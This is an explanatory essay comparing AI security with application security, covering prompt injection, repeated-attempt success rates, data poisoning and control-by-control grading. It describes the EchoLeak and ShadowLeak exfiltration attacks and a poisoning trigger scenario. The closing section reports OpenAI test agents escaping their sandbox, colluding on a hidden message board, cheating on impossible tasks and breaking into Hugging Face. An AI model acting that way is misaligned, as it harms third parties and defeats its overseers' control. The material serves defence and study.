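# AI security and application security: which controls must be new, and what the evidence on incident readiness shows

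## What application security covers and what an AI system adds

Application security protects software against misuse through threat modelling, code review, testing, access control, patching and logging. It developed around programs whose authors specified their behaviour in code. In the past few years, organisations have attached AI systems to those programs. An AI system consists of a model, its instructions, the data it reads, the tools it can call and the software around it. Much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that anyone in the organisation wrote. Both the people who run security programmes and the companies that sell to them are divided over whether the older practices can cover such a system.

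Several organisations describe what a full application security programme contains. Pravir Chandra wrote one such description in 2009, now known as SAMM and maintained by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community. OWASP's *The Model* divides the work into fifteen practices under five headings: governance, design, implementation, verification and operations. *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides it more coarsely into four groups of practices: prepare the organisation, protect the software from tampering, produce software with few vulnerabilities, and respond to the vulnerabilities that remain. NIST counts bad configuration and wrong assumptions about whom or what to trust as vulnerabilities, as well as coding bugs.

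### One web application, start to finish

Take a furniture retailer whose customers log in to a website to follow orders, change a delivery address or ask for a refund.

Before writing code, the team draws up a threat model, a list of what an attacker might want from the site and how they might get it. One threat on the list is that a customer could change the order number in the browser's address bar and see a stranger's order. To prevent this, the server checks that the order belongs to whoever is logged in. During code review, a second developer looks for that check, among other things, before the code goes live. Automated scanners then search the code for known bad patterns and probe the running site from outside. The order-number flaw is a type of broken access control, which heads OWASP's 2025 list of web application risks and turned up in 3.73% of tested applications, according to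 CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025*.

The retailer did not write most of the code it runs. A dependency inventory lists each outside library and its version, so the team knows whether to patch when a researcher publishes a flaw in one of them. Information Security Buzz reports that failures in this software supply chain now rank third on the same OWASP list, behind misconfiguration. Access control applies to programs as well as people. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access the task requires, so the warehouse screen can read addresses but cannot issue refunds. Incident response relies heavily on logs, which record who did what and when. It covers preparing for, detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from an incident.

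The retailer also depends on a payment company, so it carries out vendor review, which means checking the supplier's security before buying and during the contract. NIST suggests putting security requirements into the contract and having the supplier attest that its software meets them. Finally, an auditor asks for audit evidence, meaning records that let an independent person test whether a control exists and worked over a period. A policy document is not enough for that, but a log of who approved each release over the past year might be. NIST recommends configuring development tools to create such records as they run.

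### Adding a support agent

Now the retailer adds an AI agent, a system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools with some independence. The agent answers customers and can issue refunds of up to £100. A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg.

The customer's message goes first to the *orchestration software*, often called the harness, which is conventional code. This software assembles one long text that begins with the *system instructions*, the retailer's standing description of the agent's job and limits. Below them it adds anything relevant from *memory*, such as notes from this customer's earlier conversations, and then *retrieved documents*, such as a passage of the returns policy that a search has matched to the complaint. It also includes the customer's message, and sends the whole text to the *model*, which produces more text.

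The model can request, in a set format, the use of a *tool*, which is a function such as "look up order" or "issue refund", but it cannot access the order database itself. The orchestration software runs the tool under the *agent identity*, which is the account, keys and permissions the agent uses. It then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. These steps repeat until the model produces a reply for the customer.

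Some of these parts resemble parts of the old website. A tool is a function behind a permission check, and an agent identity is much like the service accounts that programs have used for decades. Others are less familiar. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) explains that an organisation can tightly control what comes out of an ordinary database query, because the query returns what its author specified, but that a search by meaning returns whatever seems related, which makes it harder to control what the system shares. The model also receives instructions and data in the same form, as a single long text. This opens the way to prompt injection, in which text placed where a model will read it makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

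*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes a further layer around the model called guardrails, which are filters and fixed limits on what goes in and out. The Forum's main distinction is between layers that fail unpredictably (the model and the harness) and layers where conventional fixed rules work well (tool access and the environment in which the agent runs). For example, the £100 limit holds whatever text the model produces if a developer writes it into the refund tool's code, but depends on the model's compliance if it appears only in the system instructions.

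### Who controls which part

The retailer controls only some of the seven parts, and how many depends on what it bought. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, adapts the division of duties used in cloud computing. Three arrangements cover most cases. An organisation's staff may use an outside AI service such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. The organisation may build a product on a vendor's model, reached through a platform such as AWS Bedrock. Or it may run a model itself, for instance by downloading Llama or Mistral onto machines it owns or rents.

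| Part | Staff use an outside AI service | Product built on a vendor's model | Organisation runs its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Service provider | Vendor; the organisation evaluates and chooses | Organisation, but its maker determined the training |
| System instructions | Service provider | Organisation | Organisation |
| Retrieved documents | Service provider | Shared | Organisation |
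| Memory | Service provider stores it; organisation sets rules for what staff may enter | Organisation, using the platform's controls | Organisation |
| Tools and orchestration software | Service provider | Agent platform if the organisation buys one, otherwise the organisation | Organisation |
| Agent identity | Provider supplies the mechanism; organisation decides what access to grant | Provider supplies the mechanism; organisation decides what access to grant | Organisation |

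The rows for instructions, documents, tools and orchestration follow CoSAI's allocation, with one adjustment for organisations that write their own orchestration software. The memory and identity rows are an interpretation of CoSAI's more general remarks on data and access management.

When an organisation uses an outside AI service, it controls little except what its staff enter and which accounts they connect. CoSAI makes the organisation accountable for an acceptable-use policy and for finding AI tools that staff have adopted without approval (shadow AI). CoSAI also wants organisations to decide in advance when casual use becomes a business application, based on volume of use, sensitivity of the data and importance to the business.

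Ownership becomes unclear in the middle arrangement. CoSAI's principle is that each component has exactly one accountable party, yet its own allocation lists responsibility for retrieved documents as "shared". In practice, a contract has to settle who is responsible. NIST recommends an agreement that names the party responsible for each security practice and states how the provider will attest to doing its share.

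CoSAI works through a case similar to the retailer's, in which a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. It holds the model provider responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider responsible for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is responsible for input checks and limits on data access, and the deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data and having an incident response procedure. A retailer that built its own agent has the responsibilities of both the developer and the deploying organisation.

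An organisation that runs a model in-house takes on nearly all the responsibilities, including guardrails and monitoring. CoSAI still makes the model provider responsible for the model's built-in safety behaviour, but that is little help if the organisation's only contact with the provider is a download page.

Microsoft describes much the same split and advises customers to begin with finished services, such as its own Copilot, because these leave the customer least to design and secure. Microsoft is right about the division of labour, but it also has a commercial interest in this advice. CoSAI lists the drawbacks of finished services: limited visibility into how the model behaves, dependence on the provider's safety systems, and lock-in.

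### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The term "AI security" covers two largely separate problems, attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI. In the first kind, someone might hide instructions in a complaint form that cause a retailer's agent to issue refunds it should not. In the second, a criminal might use a language model to write a convincing email to the retailer's finance department, leading an employee to pay a false invoice. This second attack would work just as well against a company that owned no AI. Megas and colleagues treat the two problems separately, as "Secure" and "Thwart", and add "Defend" for the use of AI in an organisation's own defences. The Frontier Model Forum also separates the security of agents from attackers' use of them.

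An attack can both use AI and target an AI system, as when an attacker has a model write hundreds of injection attempts. These two threats call for different controls, and sources mix them too often. CoSAI's framework concerns accountability for AI systems, but its references for the claim that unclear responsibility hampers incident response include a news report about Arup, an engineering firm that lost $25 million to a deepfake video call. The thieves deceived an employee rather than attacking an AI system.

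An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or in which the system leaks data or takes an unintended harmful action. An incident can happen without an attacker. For example, Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy, a case CoSAI also cites. The Arup fraud falls outside this definition.

### Grades of control

A *carried-over control* is an existing security control that works on an AI system unchanged, such as locks and badges on the server room. Megas and colleagues reviewed the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and noted what AI adds to each. Where they found nothing, they wrote that standard cybersecurity practices apply. They wrote this for physical access and for the protection of stored data, even though they gave the latter their highest priority for securing AI systems. Encryption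 and backups protect stored data as they did before.

An *extended control* is an existing control that works once someone changes its scope or settings to cover AI. Least privilege, for example, already limits what each of the retailer's employees and programs can access. Megas and colleagues advise giving AI systems their own traceable identities and permission policies, with each agent receiving only the access its role requires. The same principle applies to the warehouse screen, but someone has to create the agent's account, decide what the agent may do and review that decision later.

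A *distinct control* is one that an AI system needs and application security lacks. A candidate is a defence against memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually plants text in an agent's memory to change its behaviour in later tasks. Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix*, a grid of AI assets and the defences each one needs, lists this among protections that call for AI-specific tools. Someone could instead grade it as extended, arguing that checking what enters a store is input validation, which web developers have done for decades. The grade depends on whether the old check can recognise a harmful entry written as a polite English sentence.

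These grades are judgements, and the most careful public attempt at such grading, the NIST profile by Megas and colleagues, is provisional. The profile describes its choice of considerations and priorities as subjective. NIST issued it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop in January 2026 to gather comments for the next version.

### What "separate discipline" can mean

People who call AI security a separate discipline may mean that it needs its own controls, which is a claim about engineering. They may instead mean that it needs its own staff, which is a claim about hiring and reporting lines, or its own standards for building and auditing systems.

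Standards bodies have both created separate AI standards and extended existing ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, maintains its AI Controls Matrix as a separate standard. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) counts 247 control objectives in the matrix, spread over five roles, from cloud provider to AI customer. NIST instead added a supplement to its *Secure Software Development Framework* with practices specific to developing AI models, although it presents the main framework as suitable for any software regardless of technology.

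CoSAI's template for an AI governance committee includes an executive sponsor and leads for compliance, security operations, application development, platforms and vendor management. Most large companies already employ people in those jobs.

A person can accept one of these meanings and reject the other two. The retailer's head of security might agree that agent memory needs a check the company has never had, but give the work to the existing application security team and record it under the company's current framework. A bank might instead adopt a dedicated AI standard because its supervisor wants one, then find that it has run most of the listed controls for years.

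## Checking which existing controls still work on an AI system

Prompt injection is the hardest case for anyone who wants to extend application security to AI, because it resembles a problem for which web developers already have a complete fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the database carries it out. (SQL is the language that programs use to query databases.)

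Suppose the furniture retailer's old website finds orders by number. A careless developer writes code that pastes whatever the customer typed into the middle of a database command: find all orders whose number is *[typed text]*. Typing "4417" returns order 4417, but typing "4417 or 1=1" returns everyone's orders, because 1=1 is true for every order. The database parsed the whole string as a command because nothing marked which part the customer had typed.

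A parameterised query sends the command and the typed text separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the text, and the database parses it, which fixes what the command will do. The program then sends the text to fill the placeholder. If someone types "4417 or 1=1", the database looks for an order with that number, finds none, and returns nothing. This defence doesn't have to recognise an attack, so it needs no list of bad phrases and works against new wordings.

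A language model has no such gap to fill. It processes all its input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a likely next token from everything before it. A developer can put markers around the complaint and add a sentence telling the model to treat it as data, but these are also tokens, and their influence on the output depends on training.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its position in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, under the name of a technical director, David C. He had noticed that security staff with a web background tend to assume the two problems are alike, which he considers dangerous because they then expect an equivalent fix. Detectors, special training and markers all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He concludes that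 there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. The retailer's customers cannot issue refunds, but the agent can, so a customer who wants an undeserved refund has a reason to try to trick the agent. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He tells designers to assume that an attacker who gets text into the model's input can do anything its tools allow. He suggests that a language model may not suit the job if the business cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

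### The remedy is mostly old

The best argument for extending application security comes from the same NCSC post. Since nobody can repair the model, David C most emphasises fixed rules outside it that limit what the system can do. He particularly likes a rule from an online exchange between two developers, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While reading a complaint, the retailer's agent could then look up only that customer's orders and file only the requests the customer could file through the website, so an injection would gain the customer nothing. These are all forms of access control, which the retailer already practises.

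OWASP gives similar advice in its 2026 list of risks for language model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP tells designers to assume that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would miss the top ten if risks were ranked only by recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams working hard to stop prompt injection. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier methods available.

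Some experimental evidence supports putting the defence outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker adapted its attempts over campaigns of 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Disclosure is a favourable case for a filter, though, because software can often search for a known secret. A filter can't pick out an undeserved refund this way, because it looks exactly like a deserved one.

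The conventional remedy is also insufficient here. The retailer wants an agent that can decide for itself whether a cracked leg merits £100, but an agent with that permission can wrongly refund £100 at a time, either through its own error or because someone talked it into doing so. Access control caps each loss and a limit per customer caps the total, but neither helps decide whether a particular refund within those limits is right. The privilege rule also restricts agents more as they become more useful, because an assistant that reads outsiders' email and searches internal files for the same answer needs both kinds of access at once.

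### Who argues for extension, and who against

The claim that AI security is application security predates the current generation of agents. In 2023, Lai and Spring, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software system to which existing practices apply. They pointed out that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can often just break into the server it runs on. CISA has no product to sell, though the post promotes the agency's Secure by Design campaign. Lai and Spring conceded that inputs crafted to fool a model differ in practice from those that standard input validation handles.

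Chirravuri (2026) makes the claim in his title, *Why AI Security Is Just Application Security*, with little qualification. He heads AI security governance at Thales's cyber business, which sells application and data security products. He argues that the questions are still whether to trust the input, how little access to give, and how to prove where things came from. He also admits that his teams find the real weaknesses in places their scanners "were never built to see".

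In *Inheriting the Receipts*, Brockway (2026) of TrustedSec, a consultancy that sells testing and advice, reviews identity management, data loss prevention, secure development, monitoring and incident response. He finds that each needs a new scope but does not need to be reinvented, and he thinks a company needs no new doctrine, team or budget line. His last group of recommendations fits this view less easily. He wants a record, for every tool call, of whose authority the agent acted on, a gateway that checks all traffic to AI providers, and credentials that expire when the task ends. He says such controls either carried significant overhead or did not need to exist before agents could act alone. They still count as extended controls, because each applies a familiar idea in finer detail.

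Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, reports that his testers at SpecterOps mostly find old mistakes in AI systems, such as tokens with far too broad a scope. He gives no counts to support "mostly", and the finding suits SpecterOps, which sells attack simulation with an emphasis on identity. He identifies two things as new, prompt injection and behaviour that varies between runs.

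Palo Alto Networks' *The Pilot Trap* takes the opposite view, likening the use of older tools to secure AI to putting a padlock on a self-driving car. The post ends by recommending the company's own AI security platform, Prisma AIRS. It is right that a code scanner cannot catch a poisoned model and that a firewall built for web traffic will often miss a manipulative prompt. But these are limits of particular tools, which Chirravuri accepts. The post's example of an agent that tries to delete a database is weaker still, because least privilege can prevent this by denying the agent permission to do so.

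*Why AI Security is an Architecture Problem*, a post from the networking and security vendor A10 Networks, divides an AI product into a conventional application that a team should harden and a model that it should contain. The post argues that security controls depend on determinism, meaning that the same input in the same state gives the same output. This explains a good deal about testing, but it does not explain prompt injection. A model configured to give identical output every time could still follow an attacker's text, and would then do so every time. A team therefore needs to plan for two separate problems. The model has no boundary between instructions and data, which undermines input validation, and its behaviour varies, which undermines pass-or-fail tests.

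The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. They all want tight control over what an agent can do, and none of them claims that existing scanners can analyze a model. They disagree about whether what existing tools don't cover justifies buying a separate product, and each company's position fits the products it sells.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a well-documented flaw, combines the old and new problems. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, by sending an employee one email. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from public reports but does not reproduce it.

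When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. Text in the email caused the model to put confidential details in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically requested the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

Several controls stood in the way, and all of them missed it:

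- Email filtering had little to catch, because the message was plain text with no malware attached.
- Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier let it through, because the wording read like a request to a human colleague.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised one way of writing a link and missed another.
- A content security policy, the browser rule that lists where a page may load content from, blocked unknown sites. It allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
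- Least privilege did not separate the outsider's email from internal files, so both reached the model together.

The classifier was the only AI-specific control on this list. The link filter cleaned output incompletely, and the Teams service was a trusted server that fetched any address it was given. Web testers have known about both kinds of flaw for years. If the policy had excluded the Teams service, the automatic leak would have failed even with the model fully under the attacker's influence. EchoLeak is therefore quite strong evidence for extending existing controls to AI systems. It also shows that someone has to extend them deliberately, since the attacker never logged in and never used the chat window, which a traditional review would have examined first.

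Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring and deployed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before publication. Few details of the fix are public. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips that style of link and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. These changes limit what reaches the model and what can leave, but they don't teach the model to distinguish instructions from data.

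Customers had no EchoLeak patch to install or check, and the published severity scores differed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak provides evidence about controls but not about losses.

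### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose an injection works against the retailer's agent 1% of the time. A tester who tries it once will see it fail 99 times out of 100 and may record a pass. An attacker can keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

For a success rate *p* and *n* independent tries, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 300 tries it reaches 95%.

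On the old website, one well-chosen request shows whether the order-number flaw exists, because the server either checks who owns the order or does not. That result holds until someone changes the code. On the agent, a single pass is weak evidence, because an agent that fails 1% of the time will pass a single test 99% of the time, and one that fails 10% of the time will pass 90% of the time. Testers have to report the failure rate and the number of tries, and someone has to decide in advance what rate is acceptable for the harm at stake.

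Real attempts are often not independent. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates on a benchmark that the testing firm Gray Swan developed with government institutes and AI companies. An attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within fifteen, compared with the formula's prediction of about 3%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker succeeded in 3.1% of single attempts and 20.0% of the time within fifteen, compared with a prediction of 38%.

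In Anthropic's coding test, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, at least one would be expected to succeed in about 27 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Successes cluster in weak scenarios, so an average rate understates the danger in those and overstates it in the rest. Successes don't always cluster. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), attempts on one very small open model were close to independent, and the attack success rate rose from 86% after three tries to 99.6% after ten.

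The formula can also greatly underestimate the risk, because a good attacker learns from each failure, which raises *p*. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from live websites and tried them on seven models acting as browser agents. Replayed word for word, the injections worked on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. When another AI revised them after each failure, for up to 64 tries, they worked on 31% of tasks for the most resistant model and 95% for the least. A team that tests only with known attack strings will measure the lower, word-for-word replay rates.

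The attacker's ability also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a test in which sixteen AI agents worked together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and leaderboards. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 tries. When Argon itself ran the attack, resistance fell to 87%, and to 66% after the full 320 tries. The researchers switched off the defences that Google normally places around its models, and the goals were unrelated tool calls that need not cause harm, so the figures do not measure the risk to a finished product. They do show that a test result can become outdated when attackers gain a stronger model, even if the tested system has not changed.

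Vendors of AI security tools also publish rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on realistic office tasks and includes some of the newest models. PromptArmor sells AI risk products and benefits from alarming numbers, but the best rates it reports are low.

| Test | Model under attack | Tries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 2.4% |
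| PromptArmor, office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 10.0% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, revised attacks | GPT-5.5 | 64 | 65% of tasks |
| Anthropic, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% of scenarios |

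The rows come from different tests and do not rank the models. They do rule out treating resistance as a yes-or-no property.

Another Anthropic test from the same year gave a more hopeful result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its headline from this test, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The model had two further layers of protection, a detector on incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With neither in place, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with the model's extended reasoning on and in 15 with it off. This is a good result for layered defence, but it does not yet prove that the problem is solved, because zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of around 2%.

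Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact system they face, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Conventional controls can therefore reduce *n*, the number of attempts. For example, the retailer can limit how many complaints one account may file and suspend an account after several blocked tool calls. This does little against an attacker who puts one injection on a public web page that thousands of agents read, because each reading is another attempt and each victim sees only one of them.

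### The controls one by one

**Threat modelling** still works as a method but needs a wider scope. The retailer's team used to ask what a customer could type into each field. Now it also has to list every source of text that can reach the model, including supplier documents and old notes in memory, as well as every tool the model can request and every place its output appears. Reddy and Gujral recommend extending existing reviews in the same way. An agent that can both read private data and act or send things out deserves particular attention, because an injection can make it send out that data or act on it.

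**Input validation** still works on anything with a fixed format, such as an order number or the amount in a request that the model sends to the refund tool. But a complaint in ordinary English has no format to check. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit.

Detectors that use a model to judge the text do better, but they also flag harmless text. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the best general model they tested as a detector, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless web pages. At that rate, a retailer that receives 1,000 honest complaints a day would hold up about 140 of them. A small detector trained for the purpose wrongly flagged only 1% to 7%. Screening free text is a distinct control that lets some attacks through, and a model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed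 an injection, the same model had flagged it in a separate detection test.

**Code scanning** still works on the orchestration software and the tools. For example, a scanner can find code that passes the model's output straight to the operating system as a command. Scanning cannot detect behaviour that training has stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

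An attacker can reach those weights through data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. For example, the retailer might train its model further on two years of complaints and staff replies. If a fraudster spent those years filing small, plausible claims that all contained the same odd phrase, and staff paid them, the model might learn to approve refunds whenever the phrase appears. It would otherwise behave normally, so it would pass ordinary tests. Code review would find no altered code, and the access logs would contain only customers' form submissions. SC Media lists data and model poisoning among the ten risks in OWASP's 2026 edition, separately from supply chain risks.

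The retailer can extend familiar controls to defend against poisoning by recording where each dataset came from, restricting who can add to it, and looking for odd patterns before training. Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger is a distinct control, and it is difficult because the tester has to guess a phrase that only the attacker knows. Palo Alto Networks recommends scanning weights and datasets for poisoning but gives no detection rates.

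Existing controls address some of the risk from tampered model files. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs as soon as software opens the file, so attackers can use them to deliver ordinary malware. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem. Lai and Spring were already asking developers to guard against this kind of code execution in 2023. A digital signature shows whether anyone altered the weights after the publisher signed them, but not whether the publisher trained the model on bad data.

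**Dependency inventory** needs new entries. Lai and Spring wanted organisations to list models and their data alongside software libraries, and wanted AI vulnerabilities to get CVE identifiers, as EchoLeak later did. Brockway adds system instructions and model versions to the inventory and puts both under change control, because editing a sentence in the instructions can change what the agent does, just as editing a line of code can. An organisation that rents a model can record its name and version, but usually only the vendor can say what went into its training.

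**Access control** matters more on an AI system than it did before, because it must still work when the model fails. A useful rule from A10's post is that the system should authorise every action independently of the model's recommendation. In the retailer's case, the refund tool checks the order, the customer and the amount itself, and does not accept the model's output as evidence that a manager has approved an exception. The principle is decades old, but applying it to an AI system requires changing the old settings. Van Tuyl describes companies connecting models to everything to make them useful and abandoning least privilege in the process.

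**Testing** has to measure how often attacks succeed instead of relying on single checks, and it has to use attackers that adapt. This extends an existing control, since fuzzing, which bombards a program with malformed inputs, already runs millions of tries. But large totals can mislead. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools, one of which found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained the model on each collection and attacked it again. Attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on the larger collection, and in up to 11 against the other. The researchers think this happened because the tools reworded a few tricks thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in three of four set-ups, so buyers should ask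 a vendor that reports withstanding thousands of attacks how many different ones there were.

**Patching** works as usual on the servers, libraries and orchestration software. A weakness in the model itself can't be patched the same way. Instead, the developer retrains the model so that attacks succeed less often. The Hacker News (2026) gives an example from OpenAI. A class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a software team would not consider a bug fixed if it still appeared at that rate. Retraining against attacks is therefore a separate control from patching, and most organisations depend on the vendor for it. They can repeat their own tests when the model version changes, and block the routes by which data could leave the system, as Microsoft did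 with EchoLeak.

**Monitoring** requires new records. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, since an attacker will usually have to refine an attack before it works. Events that look harmless individually may together form an attack. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of an agent that carries out a ransomware attack by listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each of which is a routine administrative task.

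Some of the evidence may also lie outside the organisation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in 2025. A crafted email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker. The request left from the provider's servers, so it could be missing from the customer's browser and device records. Customers can monitor such a service only as far as the provider supplies logs.

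| Control | What happens on an AI system | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The method works once it covers every source of text, every tool and every output channel | Extended |
| Input validation | Works on fixed formats and tool requests; cannot separate instructions from data in free text | Carried over for fixed formats; distinct for free text, with leaks and false alarms |
| Code scanning | Finds flaws in tools and orchestration code; cannot read behaviour in the weights | Carried over for code; extended for model files; distinct for hidden triggers |
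| Dependency inventory | Needs models, datasets and system instructions, with versions | Extended |
| Access control | Limits the damage when the model follows an attacker; cannot judge actions within the limits | Extended |
| Testing | A single pass means little; needs repeated tries and adaptive attackers | Extended |
| Patching | Works on the software; retraining lowers the model's failure rate without bringing it to zero | Carried over for software; distinct for the model |
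| Monitoring | Needs prompts, outputs and tool calls, some of which only the provider holds | Extended |

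## Using incident reports to find which control failed

Unlike tests, which can show that a control might fail, incident reports show which controls did fail when something was at stake. However, the people who write them usually have a reputation, a product or a legal position to protect. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what the victim has confirmed, but many reports mix these together. A security team mostly needs to know what the system permitted, because it can change that, while headlines focus on what the models did.

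It helps to ask the same five questions of every report:

1. How did the incident begin?
2. Which control failed?
3. Who noticed, and after how long?
4. How did people contain it?
5. Which records allowed anyone to reconstruct it?

Most incidents get past several controls, so it is rare that only one failed. A workable test is to look for the control that would have prevented the harm whatever the model did. Someone can receive the first signal of an incident weeks before anyone understands it, and a report may give only the later date. The records matter because readers need them to judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

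### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing such work, in order to measure their full ability. The isolated environment that was supposed to contain the agents failed, and they reached the internet. They then got into Hugging Face using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and weaknesses in the company's own systems.

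The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour comes from outside both companies. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The three found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and had started looking for ways to cheat.

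The main source on detection and response is the technical report OpenAI published in August, which includes a good deal that was not in the July statement.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs exchange messages and reach the internet | An OpenAI team sees some of this around the time; OpenAI describes no escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents probing the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
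| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes credentials and rebuilds it; tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI reacts |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, with the attacker unknown | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in touched its data |
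| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | It informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

OpenAI's monitoring tools worked better than the decisions that followed. The alert of 27 June was correct, and staff traced it to the right source. But the agents were taking a hacking test, so hacking was expected. The responders apparently had no rule for telling permitted attacks from forbidden ones, or for stopping a test when they weren't sure. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance in early July. Fifty-five days passed between 26 May and 20 July.

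The alert that finally led to the discovery was about a different incident, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that reached Hugging Face. Without it, the link might have taken longer to find.

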